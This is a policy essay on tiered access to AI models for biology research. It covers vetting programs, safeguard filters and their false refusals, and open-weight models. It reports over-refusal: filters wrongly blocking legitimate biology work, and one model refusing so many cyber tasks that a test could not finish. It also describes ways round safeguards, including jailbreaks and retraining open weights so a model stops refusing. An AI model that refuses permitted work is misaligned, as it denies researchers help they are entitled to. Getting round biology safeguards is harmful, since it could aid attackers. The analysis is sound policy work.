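OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, now called Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and requires an additional review. Only a limited set of organizations in the Research tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, who have passed a harder check.

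The program is designed for institutions, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access. A university lab in the United States can apply through its head scientist, but a lab abroad needs its university or institute to have an agreement with OpenAI. That could exclude some of the small public-health labs that would see a new disease first.

OpenAI also runs Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched on May 29, according to the trade publication R&D World. It supports trusted developers and public-health teams that use the model for early detection, diagnostics, outbreak response and medical countermeasures (drugs and vaccines against a biological threat). Government and public-health teams can request access for this work, subject to review.

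Anthropic gives vetted scientists its general model with looser filters instead of a separate biology model. It worked with the US government to set up the Life Sciences Verification Program and announced in August that the first participants had enrolled. Access was still limited to American organizations on September 1, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Mythos 5.1. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life-science companies, noted in September in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that Anthropic had described its vetting only in general terms. Outsiders could learn much more about the rules for Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers.

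Google DeepMind takes another approach with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. In cybersecurity, by contrast, even Glasswing's partners use a hosted model. DeepMind's rule keeps the weights from drug companies, which might compete with Google, but a university affiliation is little evidence of what someone intends to do with the weights.

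| Program | Who can qualify | Who checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a business agreement | OpenAI | An older Rosalind model with its own safeguards |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organizations that pass a further review | OpenAI | Research versions of Rosalind, including GPT-6 for some |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology filters |
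| AlphaFold 3 weights | Noncommercial users | Google DeepMind | A copy of the model |

### Managed access to biological tools and data

Many biological AI tools come from developers much smaller than OpenAI, and NTI's framework is meant to help them decide what to publish. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk. Anyone should be able to download a tool at the lowest level, but users of the other three should first show the developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, that they have a legitimate purpose.

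How strictly users are checked also depends on what they receive. A developer that hosts the tool keeps control of it, so it can apply the easier check meant for a lower level of risk. More researchers can then get access than under a rule that treats every kind of access alike. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Without it, an academic team might publish the weights because it can't afford to run a service.

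Someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model without access to the original weights. Keeping the weights private therefore offers little protection if the data is public and training is cheap.

Some proposals therefore restrict the data as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a paper in Science on governing biological data. One scheme sorts information about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much it could help a model learn dangerous abilities, and sets different technical restrictions for each level.

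Biologists are used to some access controls. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. The rules for human genome data are often much stricter. New controls would work best on data that nobody has published yet, since a government can't recall the copies people already have.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of identity checks on users, modeled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers to prevent money laundering. They prefer these checks to filters because filters suit biology poorly. A filter can recognize a known dangerous sequence, but nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar one will do, so a new threat may pass unnoticed.

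Identity checks can also miss state weapons programs, which can employ scientists with genuine credentials. US intelligence agencies think several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The checks would work better against a lone amateur, who has neither a laboratory nor an employer to vouch for him.

### What wrongful refusals cost

Harmless and harmful biology can look alike even to an expert. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

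Anthropic considered Fable 5 able to give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. When it released the model in June, it therefore blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent those questions to a weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate honest users, but waiting for better filters would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

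In August, a new filter reduced these switches by about 85%, which helped patients, students and doctors the most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the people most likely to develop a new vaccine or treatment were still waiting for access. Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

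According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards would wrongly interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so a virologist might still have run into the filter nearly every time.

IntuitionLabs also reports that the August update cut total switches by about 67% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, but by only 7% on its developer platform. If biology-related switches fell by 85% on both and other switches stayed the same, biology had caused about four-fifths of all switches on Claude.ai before the update and about one in twelve on the developer platform. These figures count interruptions and don't measure how many experiments the filter delayed or how many researchers gave up.

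How much a scientist loses without access to a restricted model depends partly on how good the alternative is. On a protein-design test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for the weaker Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A scientist who had Opus without safeguards would lose little on that task. Ordinary customers get Opus only with safeguards on, so for many of them the safeguards may matter more than the choice of model.

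In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous requests, according to IntuitionLabs. Tightening the safeguards to catch more of the rest would probably also block more vaccine research.

### What defenders could do with a few months

Better models can already speed up the first steps toward a medicine. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, including one from the dangerous Nipah virus, and outside laboratories tested the results. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a team that wants ten working designs would need to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100.

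After designing a protein that binds well, researchers still have to find out whether it is safe, whether it works in people and how to make it in quantity. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that AI has produced discoveries fastest in fields like mathematics, where checking an answer is quick. Drug trials are slower because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, however good the model that designed the drug.

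Getting access also takes time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners in June, enrolled its first life scientists by August, and was still running the program by invitation in early September. If the head start lasted five months, about as long as Mythos Preview's did in hacking, many scientists would have had half of it or less.

Defenses differ in how much they could gain from such a short period:

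- **Screening of DNA orders** could improve within weeks or months, since a few companies can update their software. NTI is working on a related problem: its Yassif describes a new standard for labels that would tell DNA makers what an AI-designed sequence is supposed to do. Persuading every company in the world to screen would take longer, and a better model wouldn't help much.
- **Early detection** could benefit from models that pick out an unusual virus in a large amount of genetic data. But somebody still has to collect samples in many places, and setting up the laboratories could take years.
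- **Protective equipment** mostly needs money, factories and storage. Governments could start stockpiling better masks without any access to a restricted model.
- **Vaccines and treatments** gain the least from a single head start. A project that began on the first day and moved as fast as the Covid vaccines would finish about six months after a five-month head start ended.

Developers also can't test a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, a problem they don't have with a patch. Making the pathogen to prepare for it could be more dangerous than waiting. Defenders might do better to use the time on methods that work against whole families of viruses, or on factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, though neither would be finished in five months.

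### Barak's case for buying time

Barak argues that AI companies won't always be able to keep dangerous biological information from people, because open-weight models keep getting better. He therefore sees refusals as one way to "buy time" and wants governments and companies to use that time to build defenses that don't depend on refusals, such as early detection, rapid vaccines, protective equipment and DNA screening. Most of these would also help against natural pandemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack ever came.

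There is evidence that the time may be short. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology or offensive cyber tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

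GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use tasks, but an honest scientist might also ask for help with them. The result doesn't establish that the model would help someone who openly said they wanted to hurt people. Even if it refused, that would matter less than a refusal from a hosted model, because users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Developers can also add a separate filter, such as the one the French company Mistral released around the same time. The filter may help a business run an open model responsibly, but an attacker would leave it off.

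Closed models can be jailbroken too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the two companies can at least fix these weaknesses.

GLM-5.2's capabilities matter as much as its refusals. SaferAI compared it with models weaker than Fable 5, which Anthropic thought could give attackers significant help. An open-weight model that answers every question may still leave an amateur stuck if it lacks the necessary knowledge. Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at hacking, but this is weak evidence that it also came close in biology.

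AI capabilities in biology may also take longer to copy than those in hacking, because a computer can't check many biological answers during training, and Fable's filters leave competitors few answers about professional biology to learn from. Controls on pathogen data could lengthen the delay. If this is right, restrictions give defenders more time in biology than in cybersecurity, although biological defenses also take longer to develop.

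### Permanent or temporary restriction

Supporters of permanent restriction can argue that a dangerous biological design stays dangerous. In cybersecurity, a developer can release a model after defenders have fixed the flaws it would find, but people remain vulnerable to most of the things that could make them ill. A permanent list of approved users would also exclude fewer honest people in biology than in cybersecurity, because nearly every organization has software to protect, while few laboratories do the riskiest biological work, such as studying how viruses become more contagious.

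Those who want temporary restrictions can reply that restrictions can't really be permanent. If anyone can download a model that gives the same answers, refusals by hosted models mostly inconvenience honest scientists. Refusals would still have some value against attackers too unskilled to run an open model, but those attackers are also the most likely to fail at the physical work. And if restrictions delay a treatment by a year, some patients die who would have lived, although nobody can say which ones.

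Permanent limits make more sense for things people can keep under control. DNA synthesis companies can keep screening orders no matter which models are available. Laboratories can withhold the most dangerous new data, and developers of the highest-risk tools can keep the weights on their own servers. These limits don't require a general model to refuse a pharmacist's question about toxins.

Restrictions on general models are better suited to being temporary, but a fixed date would be a poor way to end them. A government could instead lift them in steps, each tied to progress in defense, such as how many DNA companies screen their orders, how soon laboratories would notice a new virus, and how long a vaccine would take to produce. It could also start with the least risky subjects, as Anthropic has done by opening everyday medical questions to everyone while reserving professional research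 for vetted scientists. Work that could make a pathogen more dangerous should come last, and some of it may never be safe to open to everyone.
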